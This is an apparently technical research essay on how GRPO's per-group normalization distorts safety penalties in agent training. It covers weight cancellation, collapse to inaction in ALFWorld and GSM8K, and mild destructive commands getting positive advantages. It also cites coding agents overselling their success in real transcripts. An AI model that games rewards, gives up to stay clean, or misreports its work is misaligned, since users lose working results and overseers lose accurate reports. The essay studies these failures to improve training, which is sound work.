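At λ = 0.99 the designer is almost indifferent between a violating success and a clean failure, whose rewards differ by only a hundredth of the reward for a success, yet GRPO reinforces the violation as strongly as if there were no penalty. At λ = 1.01 it suppresses the violation just as strongly. The group provides no learning signal only when λ is exactly 1, because all eight scores are then equal. Software usually adds a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, but the constant is too small to smooth out this jump. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* used a framework that sets it to one millionth, while σ_S at λ = 0.99 is 0.005.

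The price formula still holds, though its numbers look odd. At λ = 0.99, the price of a violation is 0.99/0.005 = 198, and success is worth 1/0.005 = 200. The difference is 2, the usual gap between the two kinds of rollout in an evenly split group. Only this difference affects training, because the rollouts that succeed are the same ones that violate.

With mean-centring alone, the advantage passes smoothly through zero, so the jump comes entirely from dividing by the standard deviation σ_S. Only the mean subtraction gives rise to the break-even weight.

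A single clean success removes the jump. If one of the four failures is replaced with a clean success at λ = 0.99, the scores are 1 for the clean success, 0.01 for each of the four violating successes and 0 for each of the three remaining failures. The corresponding advantages are +2.65, −0.36 and −0.40. The violating successes, which were fully reinforced before, are now suppressed, even though neither λ nor their behaviour has changed.

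Such a clean success is least likely to occur on the hardest tasks. The first row of the earlier table, where the only success in eight is a violation, is also a case of R = C. It has the table's highest price, 3.02, but also the strongest reinforcement of the violation, +2.65. That reinforcement would be the same at any λ below 1. A high price on hard tasks therefore doesn't show that training discourages violations there.

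### How the price varies across tasks

When the group has no violations, σ_S is √(p(1 − p)). *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) gives the resulting advantages as √((1 − p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure. With one success in eight, these equal +2.65 and −0.38, as in the first worked example.

They also work out what training on these advantages maximizes. Mean-centring alone improves the success rate p. Dividing by σ multiplies each task's contribution by

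1 / √(p(1 − p))

and in large groups this amounts to improving 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p. The two quantities reach their maximum together, when the agent solves everything, but they value progress differently along the way. Going from 5 to 6 percent success raises the second quantity by 0.044, and going from 50 to 51 percent raises it by 0.020.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, called this the question-level difficulty bias. It noted that reinforcement learning commonly normalizes advantages over a whole batch, treating all questions alike, whereas GRPO normalizes them separately for each question. Its experiments do not show how much the bias matters on its own, because Dr. GRPO also removed a division by response length.

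When violations are rare, they barely affect σ_S, and the price of a violation is close to λ/√(p(1 − p)). At λ = 0.5, the price is 1.0 on a task the agent solves half the time and 2.3 on one it solves 5 or 95 percent of the time. The value of success rises by the same factor, so within each task the trade-off between success and violations stays as the designer set it. But all tasks share one model, and a habit learned on one task carries over to others.

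Suppose the agent develops a habit of discarding uncommitted changes before it starts a task. On a hard task, which it solves 5 percent of the time, the habit raises the success rate by 1 percentage point. On a medium task, which it solves half the time, the habit raises the violation rate by 3 points and doesn't improve the success rate. At λ = 0.5, the total change in average score is 0.01 − 0.5 × 0.03 = −0.005, so the habit is harmful by the designer's standard. But GRPO multiplies the hard task's contribution by 4.59 and the medium task's by 2. The sum becomes 0.046 − 0.030 = +0.016, so training strengthens the habit. One success on the hard task now outweighs more than four violations on the medium task, instead of the two that λ = 0.5 implies.

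These figures assume large groups, and small groups limit the effect. With rewards of 0 and 1, a group of eight with at least one success and one failure has σ_R between 0.33 and 0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that dividing by σ_R in such a group stays within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant. Larger groups allow more variation. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that a lone success gives a σ_R of 0.24 in a group of 16 and 0.12 in a group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used. In a group of 64, the factor is about 4.

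With small groups, GRPO also gives successes on hard tasks too little credit. If the agent solves a task 5 percent of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight contain no success, and the agent learns nothing from them about how to succeed. In the remaining groups, the average success rate is 15 percent, so the group mean is too high a baseline. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error without removing it. On sufficiently easy tasks, the error reverses and correct answers get too much credit.

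With a safety penalty, the limit of 1.51 no longer holds, because S takes more than two values. Among groups of eight with both successes and failures, the price at λ = 0.5 ranges from 0.67, when the group has four clean successes and four violating failures, to 3.02, when the only success is also the only violation, a factor of 4.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* describes a similar problem with fractional rewards. It trained recommenders on the share of up to 40 people who had named an item, and found that normalization could give a hit on an item named by one person the same advantage as a hit on an item named by all 40. One training run diverged, but another, which also controlled response length, did not, so the paper treats the 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

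### The standard deviation as the size of the update

Dividing by σ gives extra weight to tasks the agent almost always or almost never solves, yet GRPO learns most from tasks it solves about half the time. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, use an identity for rewards of 0 and 1 to explain how both can be true. Let k of G rollouts succeed, and let s₊ and s₋ be the averages of ∇ log π over the successful and failed rollouts, respectively.

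1. Each success has an advantage of (G − k)/(Gσ) and each failure has −k/(Gσ).
2. Averaging advantage times ∇ log π over the group gives k(G − k)/(G²σ) · (s₊ − s₋).
3. For rewards of 0 and 1, k(G − k)/G² equals σ².
4. The update is therefore σ · (s₊ − s₋).

The difference s₊ − s₋ points from what failed rollouts did toward what successful ones did, and σ sets how far the update moves in that direction. Thrampoulidis and colleagues had already derived this expression as a step toward their result for large groups. Bay and Yearick use it to relate three algorithms. GRPO's update is proportional to σ. Dr. GRPO does not divide by σ, so its update is proportional to σ². DAPO, another variant, divides by σ as GRPO does but replaces every group whose σ is zero with a new one.

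In a group of eight, a medium task with four successes has a σ of 0.5 and a σ² of 0.25, while a harder task with one success has a σ of 0.33 and a σ² of 0.11. The harder task's update is therefore 66 percent as large as the medium task's under GRPO and 44 percent as large under Dr. GRPO.

Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this shift on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. In large groups, problems with a success rate below 10 or above 90 percent would account for 13.9 percent of the total update under Dr. GRPO and 24.7 percent under GRPO. They then simulated training with groups of eight on 6,000 problems drawn from the same distribution, and the shares were 14.3 and 17.0 percent. The difficulty bias is therefore modest at this common group size, but it still affected learning. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of problems had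 an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. However, each simulated problem had its own parameter, so learning could not carry over from one problem to another, whereas in a language model it would.

The identity does not hold for S, which takes up to four values, but the same algebra gives a close relative. Applying steps 2 and 3 to the task reward and the safety cost in turn, and dividing both by σ_S, gives

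update = [ σ_R² · (s₊ − s₋) − λσ_C² · (v₊ − v₋) ] / σ_S

where v₊ and v₋ are the averages of ∇ log π over rollouts with and without a violation. In the group with four successes and one violation among them, at λ = 0.5, the coefficient on the task difference is 0.54 and the coefficient on the safety difference is 0.12. The second is less than a quarter of the first, although one violation nominally cancels half a success. The shortfall arises because only one rollout in eight violated, which makes σ_C² smaller than σ_R².

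If all eight repairs fail, σ_R is zero and the task term vanishes, but a single violation keeps σ_S above zero. DAPO discards such a group only if it filters on the task outcome. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) points out that filtering on the total score lets the group through. The entire update then comes from the penalty.

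## When every attempt has the same outcome, the weight can cancel

Suppose all eight repair attempts fail the hidden test, and one of them runs a destructive command. Every task reward is 0, so the violator scores −λ, the other seven score 0, and the group mean is −λq, with q = 1/8. Only the cost varies within the group, so the standard deviation of the scores is λ times that of the cost:

σ_S = λσ_C = λ√(q(1 − q))

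Dividing the violator's distance from the mean by σ_S gives its advantage:

A = −λ(1 − q) / (λ√(q(1 − q))) = −√((1 − q)/q)

If all eight attempts in a group fail and one of them commits a violation, the penalty weight λ cancels out of the advantage. At λ = 0.5, the violator scores 0.4375 below the group mean and the standard deviation σ_S is 0.165. Dividing the first by the second gives an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65. At λ = 0.05, both numbers are ten times smaller, so the advantage is unchanged. Each attempt that fails without a violation gets +0.38 at either weight.

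The advantages are the same if all eight attempts pass, because every score and the mean rise by 1 together. In a same-outcome group, where every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, an attempt with a violation therefore has an advantage 1/σ_C lower than one without, which is 3.02 here. This gap is the same for any positive weight and disappears when the weight is zero.

The update from such a group reduces to −σ_C · (v₊ − v₋), where v₊ and v₋ are again the averages of ∇ log π over rollouts with and without a violation. Bay and Yearick derived the same identity for the task reward, which the safety cost replaces here. With mean-centring only, as in Dr. GRPO, the update would be −λσ_C² · (v₊ − v₋), which scales with λ. When one rollout in eight has a violation, the coefficient's magnitude is 0.33 under GRPO at any positive λ, while under Dr. GRPO it is 0.055 at λ = 0.5 and 0.0055 at λ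 = 0.05.

A single different outcome brings λ back. The table gives the price of one violation in a group of eight.

| Group | Price at λ = 0.5 | Price at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| All fail or all succeed | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| One clean success, violation in a failure | 1.28 | 0.15 |
| Four successes, violation in one of them | 1.08 | 0.10 |

Cutting λ tenfold reduces the effective penalty about tenfold in the mixed groups but does not change it in the same-outcome group. At λ = 0.05, the effective penalty for the same destructive command in a failed attempt is 3.02 if the other seven attempts also fail and 0.15 if one of them passes.

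Suppose half of a batch's 100 groups match the first row and half match the last. A designer who finds the agent too cautious cuts λ from 0.5 to 0.05, expecting the penalty to shrink by 90 percent. But the sum of the normalized penalties over the batch falls only 24 percent, from 205 to 156. The same-outcome groups' share of that sum rises from 74 to 97 percent, so most of the remaining penalty comes from tasks on which the agent learned nothing about how to succeed.

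Weights that reflect severity also cancel. Suppose the only violation in one all-fail group is resetting a scratch branch, weighted at 0.05, and the only violation in another is deleting a home directory, weighted at 5. Both violating attempts get an advantage of −2.65. The weights matter only when both violations occur in the same group. In that case, the deletion gets −2.65 and the reset gets +0.35, slightly less than an attempt that fails without a violation.

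Because of the small constant ε that software adds to σ_S, the cancellation is not quite exact. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, keep this constant in their derivation. For a safety cost in a same-outcome group, their result becomes

A = −(C − q) / (σ_C + ε/λ)

They set ε to 0.000001, so at λ = 0.05, ε/λ is 0.00002, which is negligible beside a σ_C of 0.33. A designer would have to lower λ to about 0.000003 to halve the violator's advantage. If ε were 0.0001, λ would have to be about 0.0003, still far below any weight a designer would normally choose.

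Same-outcome groups are common. Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model on chains of file operations that it initially completed about 8 percent of the time. When they rewarded only the outcome, 65 percent of training iterations produced no update because every attempt had failed with the same score. If a penalty had varied among those attempts, it alone would have determined the update.

### Agents rewarded for predicting what they will see

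Two papers directly test the consequences of this cancellation. One rewards agents for predicting their next observation and the other penalizes long answers to mathematics problems, so neither tests a safety penalty.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* trained agents on ALFWorld's household tasks, with four attempts in each group. Success earned 10 points and failure 0, with a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions. At each step the agent also predicted a few features of its next observation, such as the agent's location and whether objects would be visible, and a rule scored the prediction from 0 to 1. The agent earned λ times the change in that score since the previous step. These changes add up to the last score minus the first, so at λ = 0.1 the prediction reward could alter an attempt's total by at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

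Adding the prediction reward nevertheless made the agents fail nearly every game. Without it, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters completed 17.9, 42.9 and 45.0 percent of 140 test games. With it, they completed 0, 0.7 and 0 percent, while their predictions became perfectly accurate. A collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for one that hadn't collapsed, and repeated its previous action 93 percent of the time. The paper's title refers to the puzzle, from theories of the mind, of why a creature that tries to minimize surprise doesn't stay in a dark room.

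Early in training, every attempt failed in many groups, so differences in prediction dominated those groups' advantages. Training made the agents more predictable, which made them succeed less often and produced more all-fail groups. In two runs that recorded it, the share of all-fail groups rose to 100 percent and stayed there.

The paper's proposition covers a group in which every attempt fails and two secondary terms vary. Each attempt scores a constant plus λs − p, where s is its accumulated prediction reward before weighting and p is its penalty for invalid actions. If λ times the spread of s is much larger than both the spread of p and ε, the advantage tends to (s − mean(s))/σ_s, and λ cancels. If the spread of p is much larger than the other two quantities, the advantage tends to −(p − mean(p))/σ_p, which also doesn't depend on λ. The weight therefore matters only when λs and p vary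 by similar amounts. The same would apply to a safety penalty alongside a small formatting penalty, because normalization removes their common scale but preserves their ratio.

Before running the comparison, the researcher registered a prediction that weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 would produce the same behaviour. The largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2 in size, respectively, and success at the end of training was 1.0, 0.0 and 1.0 percent. In a run that gradually reduced the weight λ to zero, success began to fall when λ was about 0.07 and did not recover during the final 30 or so steps, when λ was below 0.01.

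The sweep alone does not prove that the prediction reward caused the collapse, since an advantage dominated by the invalid-action penalty would also be insensitive to λ. The baseline runs rule out the penalty alone as the cause, because they had the same penalty and normalization, went through the same early period of all-fail groups, and did not collapse.

Removing only the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse. With the prediction reward still in place, the 4-billion-parameter agent completed 52.9 percent of the test games, compared with 40.7 to 48.6 percent in three baseline runs. An agent trained with mean-centring only and no prediction reward reached 57.9 percent, so the prediction reward brought no measurable benefit. A run that kept the division but dropped every all-fail group from the update reached 40.7 percent. Switching to mean-centring after a run had already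 collapsed did not help, and the success rate was zero in all 11 later evaluations.

Results from other algorithms suggest the same cause. PPO and RLOO, which don't divide by a group's standard deviation, did not collapse under the prediction reward. Neither did REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. GiGPO, which adds comparisons between individual steps but still divides by a standard deviation within each group, did collapse. Most of these tests, like the runs in the sweep, used a single random seed, but the difference between near-zero success and ordinary training is far larger than the spread among the baseline runs. All the main comparisons used Qwen3 models.

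A secondary term can also take over when the task reward varies only a little within a group, as happened in WebShop, a simulated online store. Its task reward is a matching score between 0 and 1, so strict all-fail groups did not form. Success still fell from 60.0 to 0.5 percent with a small product catalogue and from 28.5 to 0.5 percent with the full one. Mean-centring alone restored it to 57.5 percent on the small catalogue, the only version on which the paper tried it. There is less room for such small variation with rewards of 0 and 1 in groups of eight, because σ_R is either zero or at least 0.33.

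### Two hundred steps in one pool

In a group of n attempts, an advantage is largest in magnitude when one value differs from n − 1 identical ones, and its size is then √(n − 1). The lone violator in eight is such a case, so −2.65 is the most negative advantage possible in a group of eight. With four attempts the limit is 1.73, or 1.5 in software that divides by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation. Yet *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* reports advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction for its all-fail groups.

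Advantages of that size were possible because the software treated every step as a separate sample. It computed the mean and standard deviation over all the steps of all four attempts. With up to 50 steps per attempt, there could be 200 values, and the size of an advantage computed from 200 values can't exceed about 14.

Pooling steps also explains how a reward worth at most 0.1 per attempt could dominate training. The software normalized the changes at individual steps, not the total for each attempt, and those changes kept varying as long as the agent moved between different situations.

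The choice of pool would matter just as much for a safety penalty. Suppose eight repair attempts of 50 steps each all fail, and only one of the 400 steps, a destructive command, is penalized. If the software pools the steps, that step gets an advantage of −√399, or about −20, and every other step gets about +0.05. If it gives each attempt one score, all 50 steps of the violating attempt get about −2.65. The weight λ cancels in both cases, but pooling makes the command's negative advantage about 7.5 times as large and does not penalize the harmless file reads that preceded it.

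Gwak and Ritter note that the size of a parameter update depends on the gradients, the probability ratios, clipping, and any penalty for drifting from the reference model, as well as the advantage. An advantage of −20 therefore does not necessarily change the model 7.5 times as much. A designer who knows only λ and the number of attempts cannot calculate the advantage, let alone the size of the update.

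### A penalty on long answers

*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* used a simpler task, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B answered grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The model gave five answers to each problem, and each answer scored

S = R − λ · min(length/512, 1)

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and length is in characters. The idea came from a search agent whose answers had shrunk from about 24 characters to about 7 under a hand-tuned reward. When all five answers are wrong, the shortest gets the highest advantage even though it is no more correct than the others. The paper calls this a phantom advantage.

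The main experiment compared three rules for removing groups from the update, with λ set to 0.3. Accuracy started at about 0.715, and the table gives the average of four runs after 40 training steps.

| Groups removed from the update | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.080 |
| Groups in which all total scores are equal | 0.040 |
| Groups in which all answers are correct or all are wrong | 0.754 |

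Under the first two rules, answers shrank to between 3 and 18 tokens. The rule based on total scores had little effect because answers of different lengths nearly always had different scores. While training was still healthy, it removed about 2 of the 32 groups in each batch, whereas the rule based on correctness removed 16 to 24.

The paper attributes the collapse to groups in which every answer was wrong. But the correctness rule also removed groups in which every answer was right, and normalization amplifies the preference for short answers in those groups too. They were probably common, since accuracy started above 70 percent. The comparison therefore shows that same-outcome groups caused the damage, but not how much came from each kind. The ALFWorld run that dropped only all-fail groups is better evidence that all-fail groups alone can cause damage.

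Changing λ did not prevent the collapse. At weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, accuracy ended at 0.055, 0.080 and 0.000 without filtering, and at 0.033, 0.040 and 0.021 with filtering on total scores. Larger weights made the collapse faster, which is compatible with the cancellation because each batch also contained mixed groups, where λ still affects how much the penalty counts. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters fell to zero accuracy within 30 steps unless the filter used correctness.

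The paper also reports the same comparison in an existing DAPO trainer, to check that the result did not depend on a custom filter. One setting in the trainer controls whether it filters groups by total score or by accuracy. With total score, it never needed a second round of sampling to replace filtered groups during the 40 steps, and accuracy fell from 0.716 to 0.160. With accuracy, the setting in DAPO's published recipe, it needed a second round in 29 steps, and accuracy rose from 0.714 to 0.763. Each setting had one run. The run that lost accuracy gave no error or warning.

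Dr. GRPO avoided the collapse under all three filtering rules. Final accuracy on GSM8K was 0.718 with no filter, 0.747 with the total-score filter and 0.738 with the correctness filter. For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, it was 0.675, 0.639 and 0.665, whereas ordinary GRPO had ended at zero with no filter and with the total-score filter. Each result again comes from a single run, but the arithmetic explains the difference. In an all-wrong group with length penalties between 0.05 and 0.30, σ is about 0.09, and ordinary GRPO divides by it, which stretches the advantages to about ±1.4. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, which leaves them at about ±0.12, compared with about ±0.7 in a mixed group.

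Two variations of the secondary term caused no collapse, even though the division was in place and the weight still canceled in all-wrong groups. In one, the longest wrong answer scored best, and accuracy ended between 0.736 and 0.754 under the three filtering rules. In the other, a wrong answer lost λ if it lacked the expected answer marker, and accuracy ended between 0.736 and 0.769. According to the paper, extreme shortening eventually deletes the answer, while padding or formatting leaves it intact. Each variation had one run per filtering rule, and each run lasted 40 steps, which is too short to rule out a later collapse.

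A longer experiment on length penalties is harder to interpret. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps in groups of 16, with a bonus for short correct answers. When they added a length-dependent penalty on wrong answers, with weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, accuracy fell from 88.8 percent to 65.8, 61.8 and 66.2 percent respectively. The similar results across a tenfold range of weights could reflect cancellation, but one of two runs without any penalty on wrong answers also collapsed, to 59.6 percent. The reward formula printed in the paper also deducts more from short wrong answers than from long ones, the opposite of what the paper's explanation requires.

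When every answer in a group is wrong, the problem is that advantages stay at full size however small the differences in length become. Lee and colleagues describe the advantage as growing without limit as the lengths become similar, but no advantage in a group of 16 can exceed √15, or about 3.87.

### What carries over to a safety penalty

The algebra is the same whether the secondary term measures predictions, answer lengths or destructive commands. For the weight to cancel, the task reward must be constant within the group, the cost must vary, and the cost's weighted spread must be much larger than ε and the spread of any other term. A group of repair attempts that all fail, with one destructive command among them, meets these conditions if the score contains only R and C.

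The collapse happened because training amplified behaviour that prevents success. Staying in predictable places and giving very short answers both lead to more all-fail groups, which strengthen the same pressure. The algebra alone does not imply a collapse, because an agent can sometimes avoid a penalty and still succeed, for example by no longer running `rm -rf` while continuing to repair code.

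The closest parallels to a safety penalty in these experiments did no visible harm. The penalty for a missing answer marker has the same form as a 0/1 safety cost. If just one of five wrong answers lacked the marker, it would get an advantage of −2 at any positive λ. The ALFWorld baselines trained normally even though GRPO amplified their invalid-action penalty in groups where every attempt failed. Gwak and Ritter added an adjustment of at most 0.05 to the reward for answers that matched the majority. The adjustment was amplified to full size whenever all eight answers agreed, yet their preferred version raised average accuracy across four benchmarks by 2.08 percentage points over the same training without the adjustment. That training lasted only two passes over 30 problems.

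A safety penalty becomes dangerous in an all-fail group if the attempts that try hardest also commit the violations. Each clean failure gets +0.38, whether the agent nearly fixed the bug or read one file and gave up. If giving up is the most reliable way to stay clean, training reinforces giving up, which is the inaction trap again. Counting violations would not reveal the problem. The collapsed agent in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* completed no tasks, yet it made invalid actions only 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 17.3 percent for a healthy agent.

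Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on software repairs that it almost never completed. They penalized repeating a failed command or editing without testing, and rewarded running tests and making verifiable edits. The agent took 6.5 and 11.4 productive actions per attempt in two runs, compared with 1.5 when only the outcome was rewarded, and the penalized behaviours became rare. Part of the increase was inevitable because the agent was rewarded for some of those actions. It still solved nothing. The experiment shows that feedback on conduct can make an agent more active even when every attempt fails, but it does not test the cancellation, because Li and Shi normalized these signals separately from the task reward.

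A 0/1 safety cost can also stop affecting training sooner than length and prediction scores do. Two answers almost always differ in length, so a length penalty produces an advantage in nearly every same-outcome group, while a safety cost produces none once every attempt in the group is clean. Lee and colleagues found that length penalties with a simple threshold stayed stable, which they attribute to the absence of a gradient with respect to length. But GRPO never differentiates the reward, so a more likely reason is that the penalty is the same for all answers once they fall on the same side of the threshold.

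In groups where every attempt succeeds, the cancellation can even help. Favouring the clean attempts doesn't reduce success on that task, and a small λ is enough to apply the full pressure. The trade-off returns only if the model carries this preference over to harder tasks where the clean method fails.

When every attempt in a group succeeds, or every attempt fails, the designer's weight no longer determines how strongly training penalizes a violation. If each attempt gets a single score and the safety cost is either 0 or 1, the strength of the penalty depends only on how many attempts in the group contain a violation.

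## How the number of violating attempts changes the penalty

In a same-outcome group, as derived above, the penalty weight λ cancels and GRPO in effect standardizes the safety cost by its own standard deviation, σ_C. At a violation rate of q, the advantages are

violating attempt: −√((1 − q)/q)

clean attempt: +√(q/(1 − q))

Separate normalization standardizes the task reward and the safety cost, each by its own spread, before adding them. It assigns these advantages, multiplied by λ, in every group. The table below gives the values for a group of 16 before multiplication by λ. The last column is σ_C, the coefficient in the group's safety update, −σ_C · (v₊ − v₋).

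| Violating attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each violating attempt | Advantage of each clean attempt | σ_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.87 | +0.26 | 0.24 |
| 4 | −1.73 | +0.58 | 0.43 |
| 8 | −1 | +1 | 0.50 |
| 15 | −0.26 | +3.87 | 0.24 |

When an agent improves from eight violations in 16 attempts to one, the penalty for each violation rises from 1 to 3.87, although the violation itself is no worse. The group's whole update is about half as large, because the total penalty falls from 8 to 3.87. The larger penalty per violation helps to remove a habit the agent has nearly lost, but it also means that a detector's false alarm does the most harm to an attempt when all the others are clean.

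When 15 of 16 attempts violate, each violating attempt gets an advantage of only −0.26 and the clean one gets +3.87, so training mostly teaches the agent to copy the clean attempt. This works well if the agent avoided a violation by checking what it was about to delete. It works badly if the agent read one file and gave up, because giving up is then reinforced just as strongly as checking would have been.

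Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with task rewards in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*. A lone correct answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87 whether the model worked it out or guessed. They trained a small model on mathematics with a rule that gives every correct answer the same advantage. Compared with GRPO, average accuracy rose from 38.5 to 43.1 percent on four benchmarks with few possible answers, where guesses are more likely to be right, but only from 30.0 to 30.1 percent on four with open answers. This fits their explanation. However, Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, averaged 38.6 percent on the first four, about the same as GRPO, so that division alone probably doesn't account for the difference.

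### Groups without a contrast

If no attempt in a group violates, or all of them do, every cost equals the group's mean and every safety advantage is zero. Subtracting the mean is enough to cause this, so Dr. GRPO has the same problem. It matters most when every attempt violates, because the agent then gets no safety signal when it most needs correcting. When no attempt violates, the group contains nothing to correct, though the agent may still violate in later attempts.

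Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained reasoning models on harmful prompts with a safety reward of 0 or 1, and found that half of the eight-answer groups were entirely unsafe. For independent attempts, they give the probability of a mixed group as

1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G

At a violation rate of 99 percent, only 8 percent of groups of eight contain both violating and non-violating attempts. In the other groups, the model is updated only by terms that don't depend on reward, such as the penalty for drifting from the reference model and, in some set-ups, a bonus for varied output. Chen and colleagues prove that if every answer the model can reach is unsafe, this bonus spreads probability over more kinds of unsafe answer. On their difficult prompts, unsafe answers became more varied but remained common.

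GRPO can still learn from the mixed groups. In the paper's tests, it cut the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 52.3 to 18.8 percent for one model, but only from 38.2 to 32.6 percent for another. The paper's own method, which adds imitation of a safe reference answer among other changes, lowered the second model's rate to 3.2 percent. Agents face a further problem that these models did not, because the task reward still applies when every attempt is unsafe. If all 16 repair attempts run a destructive command and four of them pass the hidden test, training reinforces those four, and the safety penalty does not counteract it.

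In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO learned only after the researchers enlarged the set of training prompts. The paper attributes the earlier failure to groups of eight identical outcomes, but does not record how many such groups there were. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of signal in agents that operate phone apps. During training with GRPO, the share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 14 to 48 percent as the agents' behaviour became more uniform.

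### Violations too rare for the group

If an agent violates once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 contains at least one violator with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁶ = 1.6 percent

When violations are this rare, the chance that a group of G attempts contains at least one is close to G times the violation rate, so doubling the group size roughly doubles that chance. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) notes the same approximation for rare successes. In a batch of 100 groups, one or two on average provide any safety signal, and one batch in five has no such group.

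Some kinds of misconduct are more common than that. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 real transcripts, found that agents seriously oversold their success in 1.8 percent of sessions. At that rate, 25 percent of groups of 16 attempts would include at least one case if overselling were equally likely on every task. The share would be lower if the cases cluster on a few tasks.

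When a group of 16 contains one violator, subtracting the mean gives the violator −0.94, and dividing by σ_C multiplies that by 4.1, to −3.87. For one violator in a group of size G, the multiplier is G/√(G − 1), which is 3.0 in a group of eight and 8.1 in a group of 64. A group of 16 with one violator gets the same multiplier whether the agent's true violation rate is one in 100 or one in a million. If the software could divide by the standard deviation for a true rate of one in 1,000, the multiplier would be 32.

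Bay and Yearick measure this shortfall for task rewards by comparing the average update from a finite group with the average update from very large groups. When the agent solves a task 5 percent of the time, the average update from groups of eight attempts is 54 percent of the large-group update, and groups of 69 are needed to reach 95 percent. For a violation rate of one in 1,000 and groups of 16, their calculation gives only 12 percent.

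A weak signal partly follows from the objective the designer chose. At λ = 1, eliminating a violation that happens once in 1,000 attempts raises the average score by just 0.001. Dividing by σ_C penalizes the violation more strongly than that objective does, which many designers would welcome. But the added strength depends on how many attempts the trainer samples per task, not on how much harm the violation does.

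As group size grows, the share of groups that update the agent without containing a violation can rise before it falls. *F-GRPO* (2026) explains this pattern for rare correct solutions. A larger group is more likely to contain the rare behaviour, but also more likely to produce an update. Suppose an agent solves a task 5 percent of the time and commits a violation in one attempt in 1,000, independent of success. The share of groups that have mixed task outcomes, and therefore produce an update, but contain no violation is 55 percent at a group size of 16, 90 percent at 64 and 37 percent at 1,000. These updates may move the violation rate up or down, with no safety signal to correct it.

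False alarms can also outnumber violations when violations are rare. A detector that wrongly flags 2 percent of clean attempts produces at least one false alarm in 28 percent of groups of 16, while only 1.6 percent of groups contain a real violation.

### What happens to severity

When a group has only one violating attempt, its penalty doesn't depend on how severe the violation is. In a group of 16, that attempt gets −3.87 whether its cost is 1 or 100. Severity also canceled in the earlier example of a branch reset and a deleted home directory, but that example required every attempt to have the same task outcome, whereas under separate normalization severity cancels whatever the task outcomes are. Gao and colleagues point out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. Any difference in cost then produces −1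 and +1.

Severity affects the penalty again when a group contains two violating attempts. If their costs are 1 and 100 and the other 14 attempts in the group have zero cost, the mean cost is 6.31 and the standard deviation is 24.2.

| Attempt | Cost | Advantage, mean-centring only | Advantage after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe violation | 100 | −93.69 | −3.87 |
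| Mild violation | 1 | +5.31 | +0.22 |
| Clean | 0 | +6.31 | +0.26 |

The mild violator gets a positive advantage, so the update makes its destructive command more likely. This happens because centring gives a positive advantage to any attempt whose penalty is smaller than the group's average. In a group of 16 with two violators, it happens whenever the severe one's penalty is more than 15 times the mild one's. Chen and colleagues warn of the same problem in safety training for chat models, where an unsafe answer can get a positive advantage if the others are worse.

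With mean-centring alone, the mild violation's positive advantage does little harm, because the clean attempt's advantage is still a full unit higher. Dividing by the group's standard deviation shrinks that gap to 0.04. If the mild violation were the only violation in its group, the gap would be 4.13. One severe violation in the group therefore makes the penalty for a mild one about 100 times smaller.

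Dropping the division makes the penalty reflect severity again: a lone violator would get an advantage of −0.94 at a cost of 1 and −93.75 at a cost of 100. But updates can then become very large, as they do with a large λ. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) gives the usual defence of the division, which is that it steadies training by shrinking the advantages from prompts with widely spread rewards. A designer who wants costs to span a hundredfold range has to accept large updates or limit them in a way that loses some of the range.

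### Noise from a graded judge

Language-model judges often grade safety on a scale instead of answering yes or no. Suppose all 16 attempts are clean, so a yes-or-no rule would produce no update, but a graded judge gives eight of them a cost of 0.02 and the other eight 0.03. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if eight attempts had deleted the user's home directory and eight had not. If only one attempt had a cost of 0.03 and the other 15 had 0.02, that one attempt would get an advantage of −3.87.

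When task outcomes vary, joint normalization gives some protection against amplifying small differences in the judge's scores. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that if training combines the judge's score with the task reward before normalizing, a score that is constant within a group doesn't affect the ranking of attempts, and a nearly constant score has almost no effect. With eight successes in 16 attempts and λ = 1, a difference of 0.01 in the judge's score changes the advantage by 0.02. Under separate normalization, with the scores split evenly as above, the same difference changes it by 2.

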